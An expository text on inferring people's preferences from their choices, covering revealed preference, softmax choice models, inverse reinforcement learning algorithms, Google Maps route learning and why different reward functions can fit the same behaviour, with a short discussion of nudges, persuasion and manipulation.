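# Learning what people want from their behaviour, and using it to influence them

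## Preferences, choices and the models that connect them

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists began doing this in the 1930s with records of purchases. Shops, streaming services and social networks now do it with clicks and ratings, and engineers do it so that a robot or chatbot can serve a person who never wrote down any instructions. A model that predicts people's choices also helps anyone who wants to influence those choices.

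An online grocer records one customer's orders, clicks and messages to its customer-service chatbot for a year. It can fit a model to this record. If she was shown the same two coffees 100 times and chose the more expensive one 73 times, the model assigns numbers to the coffees that reproduce that share. The grocer can then use the model to predict next week's order. It can also intervene by moving the more expensive coffee to the top of the page or sending her a message about it, using the model to choose between the two. Fitting the model requires only the record, and prediction requires next week to resemble the past year. Intervention requires knowing how she would respond to a page or message she has never seen, which the record may not show.

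### What a choice may reflect

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Suppose the customer buys a large bag of crisps every week. She may rank crisps above anything else she could buy for the money, she may wrongly believe that this brand contains little salt, or she may reorder last week's basket with one tap without looking at it. Whether the crisps are good for her is a separate question, and we can't answer it from the purchase alone.

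Mistaken beliefs can distort large decisions. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, discuss workers who put all their retirement savings into their own employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate that stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so the investment may reflect confusion about risk rather than a taste for it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that students' educational preferences rested partly on inaccurate folk theories and changed once researchers corrected those theories.

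Habit and inertia can matter even more. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, 86% to 96% were. Slides by the economist Laibson (2010) give participation after a year as 50% when employees only had to tick a box to join, 70% when they had to state a choice, and 90% under automatic enrolment. Participation varies so much with the form that it is hard to infer a stable wish to save from it. Some employees may also take the default as advice, in which case it would affect their choice through their beliefs rather than through inertia.

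Clicks raise the same difficulty. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) describe an audit of Facebook's feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. For White users in the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower, and for Black users it ranked posts by White friends lower, even after the auditors allowed for interest in the content. Yet in a survey the same users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show this pattern. Kleinberg and Mullainathan attribute the difference to automatic clicking, and a laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase the bias supports this explanation. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that surveys can mislead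 too, because people may not report their preferences honestly and the wording of a question can sway the answer.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a "smart pantry" that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner loves Doritos and deliberately keeps only small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders bigger ones. It has predicted the owner's eating correctly but made the owner worse off by the owner's own standards. Beshears and colleagues call preferences that represent a person's actual interests normative preferences, but philosophers disagree about what those interests are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes rival views on which welfare consists of material conditions, satisfied wishes, or a mental state such as happiness. One popular refinement counts only the wishes a person would have when calm,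 fully informed and free of reasoning errors, but there is no easy way to find out what those would be.

### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without psychology and define preference through choice. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have had another for the same money or less, she has revealed that she prefers the basket she bought. The theory does not ask why. It does ask for consistency, and two purchases are enough to fail the test:

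| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Packets bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €2 | €1 | 4 coffee, 1 tea | €9 | €6 |
| Week 2 | €1 | €2 | 1 coffee, 4 tea | €9 | €6 |

In week 1 the shopper bought the coffee-heavy basket, though she could have bought the tea-heavy one and had €3 left to spend on more of either drink. If she prefers more to less, she must rank the coffee-heavy basket strictly higher. In week 2 the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking, so no single ordering of the baskets fits both purchases.

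Longer loops fail in the same way, as when a shopper reveals a preference for A over B, B over C, and C strictly over A. Economists call the ban on all such loops the generalised axiom of revealed preference. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results that follow from it, above all a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with quantity will satisfy the axiom. Afriat showed the converse, that if a finite list of purchases contains no forbidden loop, some well-behaved utility function explains every purchase on it. A computer can quickly check a list for forbidden loops. The test needs the assumption that more is better, because without it a shopper who is indifferent between everything would fit any data.

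The test therefore checks for consistency, and a person can fail it for many reasons. The tea drinker may have had guests in week 2, or have read something alarming about caffeine. The theory assumes one fixed ranking across all the purchases, but a person whose tastes change is not irrational. The options themselves can also give the person new information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves in a hurry on the next visit, when the friend offers tea or cocaine. The visitor appears to have reversed a preference because an option was added, but left because the offer revealed something about the friend.

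Because of cases like this, many philosophers refuse to equate preference with choice. Some economists still do, and treat a preference as just a pattern in what people choose. Critics of that view, notably Hausman (2012), argue that a choice between two sweets may follow directly from liking one better, but a choice of university depends on what the applicant thinks each will lead to. The same choice could come from different wants combined with different beliefs. Most economists never fully adopted Samuelson's behaviour-only view, which is better seen as a method that makes claims about preference testable but leaves out beliefs and mistakes.

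### Utility and softmax choice

A utility function represents a person's ranking of options by giving higher numbers to the options they prefer. In the theory of purchases, the numbers show only the order of preference, so utilities of 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as utilities of 200 and 1. For choices under uncertainty, the standard theory weights each outcome's utility by its probability, so an even chance of outcomes with utilities of 4 and 0 has an expected utility of 2.

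Real people do not choose the same thing every time, and a strict ranking cannot account for the grocer's customer, who takes the dearer coffee on 73 occasions out of 100. Modellers therefore usually assume softmax choice, which economists know as the logit model. Better options come up more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of their utility:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta u(A)}}{e^{\beta u(A)} + e^{\beta u(B)}}$$

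Here *u* is utility and β, the sensitivity, is how strongly choices respond to differences in utility. Suppose the more expensive coffee has a utility of 2, the cheaper one has a utility of 1, and β is 1. The exponentials are then about 7.39 and 2.72, so the probability that the customer chooses the more expensive coffee is 7.39 out of 10.11, or 73%. If β is 3, the probability rises to 95%. If β is zero, she is equally likely to choose either coffee, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she chooses the one with higher utility approaches 100%.

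Only the gap between the utilities matters, so utilities of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Unlike in Samuelson's theory, the size of the gap has meaning, because how often a person picks A over B is evidence of how much more she likes A. That extra information comes from the formula, so if she errs in some other way, the inferred gap is wrong.

The randomness has two common interpretations: the person is inattentive or makes slips, or the observer does not see everything that bears on the choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a person who always picks the best option will appear to follow the softmax formula if the hidden influences have a particular bell-like distribution, the extreme value distribution. For example, a customer who buys the cheap coffee whenever her brother visits is making no error, but her choices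 can look random to a grocer who does not know about the visits.

### Decisions over time

Many choices change what a person can do next. Modellers describe such a situation by its state (what is in the cupboard, how much money is left), the actions open to the person, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. A reward function assigns each combination of state and action a number for how good it is for the person at that moment. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Rawat and Rust note that economists also use the word "policy" for government policy, but that meaning does not apply here.

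Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them at every step, so that a sequence of rewards is worth

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 today. Discounting of this kind also goes back to Samuelson, whose 1937 paper was mainly an attempt to measure utility, according to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021). The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed actions to a reward function that would explain them.

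Under constant discounting, a plan that looks worthwhile in advance still looks worthwhile when the time comes. People often don't behave this way. Beshears and colleagues consider a task that costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, for a person who halves the value of everything that is not immediate. Well in advance, she halves both the cost and the benefit, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1. On the day itself, the cost counts in full and the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she signs up for it and then does not do it. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 she would have gone ahead, since −4 + 5.4 is positive. An observer who sees only her plans and an observer who sees only her actions would attribute opposite preferences to her, and the mathematics gives no reason to trust one over the other.

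### Predicting a choice and explaining it

A table showing that a customer chooses the more expensive coffee 73% of the time predicts her choices as well as any theory, as long as nothing changes. Explaining that rate requires an account of what she values, what she believes and how reliably she acts on them. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish models by direction. A forward model predicts a person's actions from their beliefs and goals, while an inverse model infers the beliefs and goals from the actions.

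Many tasks need only prediction. A grocer can decide how much coffee to stock without knowing why customers buy it, and a site that wants only clicks may do well by predicting clicks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan identify a problem that arises when a designer predicts behaviour but wants something else, such as satisfaction. More data then improves the prediction, but does not make the behaviour a better measure of what the designer wants.

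Explanation also matters when predicting the effects of an unprecedented change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that instead estimated what Danish car owners valued, then computed how they would behave under other taxes. In the simulations, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol made most citizens better off, increased tax revenue and reduced emissions. These results depend on how accurate the estimated preferences are and on the assumption that those preferences would stay the same after the reform.

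### Steering, persuasion and manipulation

Steering means choosing what a person sees or receives to bring about a target behaviour. The grocer steers when it moves a coffee up the page. Steering is defined by its aim and can use any means, so it includes both helpful reminders and traps. A nudge, as popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, is a mild form of steering that changes how options appear, forbids none of them, and aims at better choices. Unlike steering, coercion takes options away by force or threat.

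Persuasion, in the narrow sense, changes a person's beliefs or choices by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. Authors use these terms differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at belief or behaviour, including manipulation, and reserves "rational persuasion" for giving reasons. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping but not equivalent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding.

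Whether people notice an influence does not always settle whether it is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure among the standard examples of manipulation, and their targets usually notice them. Nudges raise the opposite problem, because they may go unnoticed without clearly being manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% death rate. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to say one of them first. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the more effective wording cannot be manipulative, since some wording is unavoidable. The encyclopedia entry responds with the example of a passenger on a crowded train who will inevitably bump into people, and who uses that fact to shove a rival for a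 job out of the door. The point is that the unavoidability of some influence does not excuse every deliberate use of it. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the surgeon has done anything wrong, and philosophers do not agree on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

This matters for measurement as well as for ethics. An experimenter can record that people changed their minds after talking to a chatbot, but the change looks the same whether a sound argument or a trick produced it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages separately from changes in what participants believe and do. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because sound arguments and tricks may both contribute to it.

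## Inferring goals from sequences of actions

A shop can interpret a single purchase, but a cyclist's left turn makes sense only when we consider where it leads. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such sequences of actions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the name for both this problem and the methods intended to solve it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible.

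An IRL algorithm needs the states, the actions, a model of how actions change the state, and demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. For a cyclist, the states are road segments, the actions are turns, and the model is the map. The modeller usually adds a list of features, which are measurable properties such as travel time and hilliness, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm then outputs the weights.

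Most of the algorithms guess the weights, compute how a person with those weights would behave, compare the result with the demonstrations, adjust the guess and repeat. Computing the behaviour means solving a full planning problem for every guess, which takes most of the computing time.

### Minutes and hills

Suppose a city records which way cyclists go at two junctions. At Mill Street they can take a flat route of 30 minutes or a hilly route of 20 minutes, and 73% take the flat one. At Park Street both routes are flat, and 88% take 20 minutes over 30. Under softmax choice with a sensitivity of 1, the logarithm of the odds equals the gap in utility between two routes:

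$$\text{Park Street: } \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2.0 \qquad\qquad \text{Mill Street: } \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.0$$

At Park Street, ten minutes make a difference of 2.0, so each minute counts for 0.2. At Mill Street, the flat route loses 2.0 more for time but still comes out 1.0 ahead, so the hill must take 3.0 off the other route. At 0.2 per minute, avoiding the hill is worth 15 minutes.

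These weights also predict a choice that nobody in the record has faced. 73% of cyclists should choose a hilly route of 20 minutes (a total of −7) over a flat one of 40 minutes (−8). Data from Mill Street alone would not be enough to make this prediction, because a strong dislike of both hills and minutes fits the 73% there as well as a weaker dislike of both.

The calculation also assumes that the 27% who rode over the hill have the same tastes as everyone else. If they own electric bikes, the hill's penalty is almost zero for them and more than 3.0 for the others. The average would still fit the choices at both junctions, but the forecast for the 40-minute route could be badly wrong.

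### Rewards that make the observed behaviour best

The first IRL algorithms, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumed that the demonstrator always acts optimally, rather than by softmax choice. A reward function fits this assumption if each observed action is worth at least as much as any alternative in the same state, which can be written as a list of linear inequalities. Many reward functions satisfy them, including one that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell chose the one that separates the observed policy most clearly from worse ones. Standard linear programming software can find it.

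If a cyclist always takes the flat route at Mill Street, any hill penalty worth more than ten minutes satisfies the inequalities. The largest penalty gives the widest separation, so the answer is whatever maximum the modeller allowed, even though we can infer from the data only that the penalty is worth more than ten minutes.

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a program can learn a task such as driving without pinning down the weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy π is

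$$V(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t)\right]$$

where *w* holds the weights, *f* the features and μ the feature counts, the discounted amount of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. Two policies with the same feature counts have the same value for every possible *w*. A robot courier whose rides match an expert's in average minutes and average hills therefore does as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, whatever those are.

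The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds weights under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to a list. It then repeats these steps, looking for weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list, and stops when the margin is close to zero. The resulting policy performs well, but the final weights need not be the expert's.

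Both methods work poorly when people's choices vary. If the Mill Street cyclists are optimal whichever route they take, the two routes must be equally good, so the hill must be worth exactly 10 minutes instead of 15. The split of 73 to 27 would then provide no information. Rawat and Rust attribute the move to probabilistic methods to this weakness, since real demonstrations contain mistakes and the features always miss something the demonstrator cared about.

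Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, loosen the inequalities by assuming an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best available behaviour. Suppose two cyclists share the same tastes and each chooses a route at most 5 minutes worse than the best one. If one takes the flat route at Mill Street, the hill must be at least as bad as 5 extra minutes of riding, and if the other takes the hilly route, it can be at most as bad as 15. Each new demonstrator can narrow the range, and they prove that under some conditions the overlap between the ranges recovers the right set of rewards even if no demonstrator comes near the optimum. The method depends on knowing the limits in advance, and a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

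### Maximum entropy

In 2008 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among the many explanations. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Of all the distributions over routes that reproduce the observed feature counts, they take the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some routes without evidence. When each action has a certain outcome, the solution is softmax choice applied to whole routes, so the probability of a route ζ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

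$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\zeta)}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{w \cdot f(\zeta')}}$$

Fitting the weights means making the recorded routes as probable as possible. The gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, turns out to be a subtraction:

$$\nabla_w \log L = \text{observed feature counts} - \text{expected feature counts}$$

For example, the cyclists' average rides from the two junctions add up to 48.5 minutes and 0.27 hills. The table compares these totals with the model's expected totals under three sets of weights.

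| Weight per minute | Weight per hill | Expected minutes | Expected hills | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0.50 | −1.5 minutes, −0.23 hills |
| −0.2 | 0 | 42.4 | 0.88 | +6.1 minutes, −0.61 hills |
| −0.2 | −3 | 48.5 | 0.27 | 0 |

When both weights are zero, the simulated cyclists take more minutes and ride over more hills on average than real cyclists do, so both weights should fall. When only the weight for minutes is negative, the simulated cyclists save time by riding over hills that real cyclists avoid, so the gradient lowers the hill weight. The fitting stops at −0.2 for minutes and −3 for hills, where the simulated and real averages match.

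A real road network has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to compute the value of being on each segment, then forwards from the start to compute how often a simulated traveller would use it. It uses these frequencies to calculate the expected counts, then updates the weights and repeats the process.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, trained such a model on more than 100,000 miles driven by over 25 taxi drivers. The model predicts a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a driver who is partway there. It can predict the destination because a driver heading for the airport is unlikely to have taken a road that leads away from it. Rawat and Rust report that the model was nearly 80% accurate on held-out trips.

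The route formula is inaccurate when luck affects the outcome. It gives extra probability to lucky sequences, as if people could choose their luck, so it makes people look fond of risk. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in people's choices, not the randomness of the world.

### Keeping several rewards in play

The methods above usually produce a single set of weights, however few demonstrations there are. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed Bayesian IRL, which instead computes a probability for every candidate reward. It multiplies each reward's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed actions under that reward.

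Suppose each minute of a ride lowers the reward by 0.2 and each hill lowers it by 1, 3 or 5, with a prior probability of one third for each value. A cyclist takes the flat route at Mill Street. That choice has a probability of 27%, 73% or 95% under the three candidate rewards, so after rescaling, the candidates have probabilities of 14%, 37% and 49%. If she takes the hilly route the next day, these become 45%, 45% and 10%. After two rides, a very strong dislike of hills is unlikely, but the other two candidates are equally likely. With many features, there are too many candidates to list, so the algorithm draws a random sample of rewards in proportion to their probability.

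The extra information is useful when a mistake could do serious harm. A route planner that has only the average hill penalty can't determine whether to check with the cyclist before sending her over a mountain. But the probabilities depend on the prior and on the assumed form of people's errors, and if the true reward is not among the candidates, a wrong one can still receive a high probability.

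### Training against a discriminator

Adversarial methods do not need a model of the world. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, needs only samples of behaviour. A neural network called the discriminator estimates whether an action in a given state came from the expert or the learner. The learner earns reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as the expert's, and both networks improve until the discriminator can no longer tell their actions apart.

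What the discriminator has learned by then is tied to the training environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) therefore split the discriminator into one part for the reward and another that absorbs the effects of where each action leads. Rawat and Rust describe how they tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" by disabling two of its legs. The imitation policy failed completely, while an ant trained afresh on the inferred reward developed a new way of crawling. The proof that the split recovers the true reward assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome, and that the reward depends only on the state. Human choices rarely meet either condition. For example, the reward often depends partly on what a person gives up to take an action.

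Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) found a way around this problem for readers of serial fiction, who weigh the price of the next episode against the prospect of later ones. They set the reward for quitting to zero, measured all other rewards relative to it, and included the text of the episodes in the state. In their simulations, publishers did best by leaving weak episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones.

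### The same mathematics in economics

Economists arrived at nearly the same equations earlier and for other reasons. Daniel McFadden developed the softmax model of single choices in 1973, and in 1987 John Rust extended it to decisions over time, such as when to replace a worn engine. The resulting field is called dynamic discrete choice. Its models add hidden influences to the reward *r*(*s*, *a*). If these have the extreme value distribution, as in the softmax model of single choices, and are independent over time, then with a sensitivity of 1 a person's choices follow

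$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

*Q* is the value of an action, including everything it leads to, *V* is the value of being in a state before the hidden influences are known, *p* is the probability of each next state, and π is the policy. Rawat and Rust show that the corrected 2010 version of maximum entropy IRL leads to the same formulas. Its gradient is the same as that of the economists' likelihood function.

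Economists and IRL researchers interpret the formulas differently. At a junction, a left turn might lead to one route worth −7 and a right turn to a fork between two routes, also worth −7 each. The logarithm makes the right turn worth −7 + ln 2, or about −6.3, so two thirds of travellers should turn right. To an economist, the fork is valuable because the traveller may learn on the way that one branch has roadworks and take the other. In IRL, the extra ln 2 is a reward for randomness itself, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person would care about that. Ramachandran and Amir's formula gives an even split, because it values each turn by the best route beyond it. If the two branches differ only by a single side street, the even split seems more realistic.

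Economists and engineers also use the reward for different purposes. Economists want to predict behaviour and welfare under a rule that does not exist yet, as in the study of Danish car taxes, so a wrong reward can ruin their predictions even if it fits the data. Engineers mostly want a machine that performs a task well, and they can accept a wrong reward if, for example, a car still drives properly. Economists have had some success with their predictions. Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin (2006) and by Lee and colleagues in which a model fitted only to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would respond in a field experiment.

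### Google Maps

In the largest published application of IRL, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a team at Google inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million training trips on a network of about 200 million road segments. The training trips came from two weeks of data from the app's navigation mode, and the team kept 10 million trips from other dates for validation.

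Learning a reward was mainly a practical choice, because each destination creates a different planning problem. A table of turns would need an entry for every combination of segment, turn and destination, whereas a reward needs only one number per segment and turn. Google can compute these numbers once, then use an ordinary route search to find the path with the highest total reward.

The team reported a gain in route quality of 16% for driving and 24% for two-wheelers such as scooters. The baseline was the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The main measure counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the route the traveller had taken on every segment. Overlap, in the last column, is the share of all segments in either of these two routes that appear in both.

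| Trips | Method | Exact matches | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| | Hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| | IRL | 49.6% | 72.1% |
| Two-wheelers, nine cities | Fastest route | 45.1% | 70.5% |
| | Hand-tuned penalties | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| | IRL | 55.6% | 75.9% |

The percentages are relative. In absolute terms, the share of exact matches rose by about 7 percentage points for driving and 11 for two-wheelers, and half of all car journeys still differed somewhere from the suggested route. The overlap rose by only 3 or 4 points, so many of the new exact matches probably replaced suggestions that were already nearly right. Barnes (2023), in the blog post *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, calls both gains global, but the two-wheeler figure comes from nine cities. Barnes also mentions live tests with users but gives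 no results.

Most of the improvement came from using a larger reward model. For driving in the nine cities, the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of trips. The new algorithm matched 45.5% with a simple weighted sum of features, and 50.3% with a neural network plus a separate parameter for every road segment, about 360 million parameters in all. Maximum entropy IRL with the same large model reached 50.1%. The new algorithm's main advantage is that it trains considerably faster, because it assumes the traveller chooses by softmax for the next ten steps and then follows the single best route.

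With that many parameters, the reward also captures things that are not preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for that segment. The bonus corrects an error in the map, which improves the directions but would mislead anyone who read the rewards as a description of what drivers value.

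All the travellers were using navigation, so the app had already suggested a route, and some matches may reflect travellers following that suggestion more than their own preferences. If the suggestions came from something like the hand-tuned baseline, the comparison would have favoured the baseline, and the true gain could be larger than reported.

### Copying behaviour without inferring a goal

Imitation learning copies people's behaviour without inferring a reward. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a programmer trains a classifier to predict the action a person took in each recorded state. This takes little computation, requires no model of the world and does not assume that people have goals.

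Suppose the city digs a tunnel at Mill Street that offers a third route, flat and 25 minutes long. Under the inferred weights, the tunnel scores −5, the old flat route −6 and the hill −7, so the model predicts that 67% of cyclists will use the tunnel. A table that records "73% flat, 27% hilly" can't provide this forecast. For a single choice like this, a classifier with minutes and hills as inputs could make the same forecast, but inferring the reward helps more when actions have delayed effects. The tunnel changes the best turn at junctions miles away, and an imitator that learned its turns from old trips will keep making them, while a planner with the inferred reward can work out new ones.

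A cloned policy's errors also accumulate, because one mistake may take it to a state that no demonstrator visited, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the total loss grows with the square of the task's length.

Research on self-driving cars provides some evidence that imitation alone is not enough. Rawat and Rust cite Lu and colleagues (2023), whose combination of imitation and reinforcement learning led to 38% fewer safety failures than imitation alone. This supports training with a reward, though not necessarily an inferred one. In another study they cite, programs trained on a hand-written reward for lap time drove as fast as people but handled the car very differently. A simple reward can evidently produce human-level results without capturing what human drivers care about.

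An algorithm that only imitates behaviour can also appear to have inferred a goal. Its reward for each action can simply be the logarithm of that action's observed probability, which is −0.31 for the flat route at Mill Street and −1.31 for the hilly one. Because these rewards differ by 1.0, softmax choice picks the flat route 73% of the time, exactly the observed rate. The same method works for long sequences, so a perfect fit to behaviour doesn't prove that an algorithm has found what people want.

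### Turning the problem into regression

Several recent methods start from imitation and then correct it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a procedure that runs on standard software. A classifier first estimates the probability π(*a*|*s*) of each action in each state. The researcher then picks a reference action *a*₀, such as doing nothing, and sets its reward to zero. A series of regressions solves

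$$Q(s,a) = \ln \pi(a|s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a_0)\right]$$

and the reward is the difference *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*₀). This *Q* is built from log-probabilities and is not the value in the economists' formulas. People often choose an action because of what it makes possible later, and the regressions remove that part. If people in some later state hardly ever do nothing, the state must offer something much better than doing nothing, so the low probability of the reference action reveals how attractive the state is.

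In experiments, the procedure recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier method based on neural networks, and it remained accurate as the number of actions grew. When people rarely do nothing, it helps to replace the single reference action with an average over several actions, but the researcher must still choose the reference using information from outside the data.

The paper also proves that this work is sometimes unnecessary. The logarithm of the observed probabilities is enough to calculate the correct difference in value between two policies in the same world with the same discount factor. Exact rewards matter when the world or the discounting changes, or when someone wants to read the rewards as a description of the person.

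Economists have used a similar shortcut since 1993, when Hotz and Miller estimated choice probabilities directly from the data to avoid solving the planning problem again for every guess. Rawat and Rust describe several successors. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) replace the model of the world with the transitions that people experienced, which reduces much of the estimation to linear regression. Oğuz and Bray (2026) report that their method makes estimation up to a thousand times faster.

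Other methods allow a person's reward to change over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the fewest changes in reward that can explain a person's actions. Their algorithm works backwards through the record of actions, extends each period for as long as one reward can explain it, and starts a new period when none can. They tested it in small simulated grid worlds, where the true reward is known.

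A drawback of estimators that learn from recorded transitions is that they assume people expected what happened. If a cyclist keeps riding over a hill because she has never heard of the tunnel through it, the algorithm will infer that she dislikes tunnels.

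## Why the same behaviour fits many different preferences

An algorithm that assumes a cyclist knows the whole map will infer her preferences incorrectly if she has never heard of a tunnel. This is misspecification, which means that the algorithm's model of how people choose is wrong. Even with a correct model, several reward functions can produce the same rides, and no number of further rides of the same kind can show which one is hers. Economists call this a failure of identification.

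### Rewards that cancel along the way

Suppose a cyclist can turn left towards the market or right towards the canal, and then rides on to work. The table gives two reward functions for her, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Route | Reward for the turn | Reward for the rest of the ride | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, reward A | −2 | −2 | −2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −3.8 |
| Market, reward B | −11 | +8 | −11 + 0.9 × 8 = −3.8 |
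| Canal, A or B | −3 | −2 | −3 + 0.9 × (−2) = −4.8 |

Under both rewards, the market route scores 1.0 higher than the other route, so under softmax choice with a sensitivity of 1 she takes it 73% of the time. Her rides therefore fit both rewards equally well, even though reward A describes someone who finds both halves of the ride mildly tiresome and reward B describes someone who dreads the market and is delighted to leave it.

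Reward B comes from reward A by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Pick any number Φ(*s*) for each state, called its potential, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for every move from state *s* to state *s*′. Here the market has a potential of −10 and every other place has a potential of zero, so arriving at the market adds −9 and leaving it adds 10. Over a sequence of moves, all the potentials in between cancel:

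$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right is zero if the destination has zero potential, and discounting shrinks it towards zero if the sequence goes on for long enough. The other term depends only on the starting point. Every action available in a state therefore changes in value by the same amount:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

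Softmax choice depends only on differences in value, so the probabilities stay the same.

The two rewards predict different behaviour if roadworks divert the left turn to the canal and the model ties each reward to the turn, wherever it leads. Under reward A, turning left is now worth −2 − 1.8 = −3.8, and the model predicts that she still turns left 73% of the time. Under reward B, she loses 11 for the turn but no longer gains the 8 for leaving the market. Turning left is then worth −11 − 1.8 = −12.8, and the model predicts that she turns left about 3 times in 10,000. Rawat and Rust state the general result that rewards that fit the same behaviour in one world can predict different behaviour in another.

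With 100 states and three actions in each, there are 300 rewards to find. The three choice probabilities in each state add up to 100%, so two of them determine the third, and observing behaviour gives only 200 independent numbers. That leaves 100 unknowns, the potentials, one for each state.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leave its average unchanged. For example, if it rains on half of all rides along the canal, a reward of −4 in the rain and 0 in the dry has the same average as −2 every time, so a rider's choice of route can't reveal whether she minds getting wet.

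### Strong preferences or consistent choices

Softmax choice multiplies utility by the sensitivity β, so behaviour reveals only the product. The cyclists at Mill Street and Park Street fit a model with a sensitivity of 1, a weight of −0.2 per minute and a weight of −3 per hill. They fit a model with half the sensitivity and twice the weights just as well:

$$1 \times (-0.2 \times \text{minutes} - 3 \times \text{hills}) = 0.5 \times (-0.4 \times \text{minutes} - 6 \times \text{hills})$$

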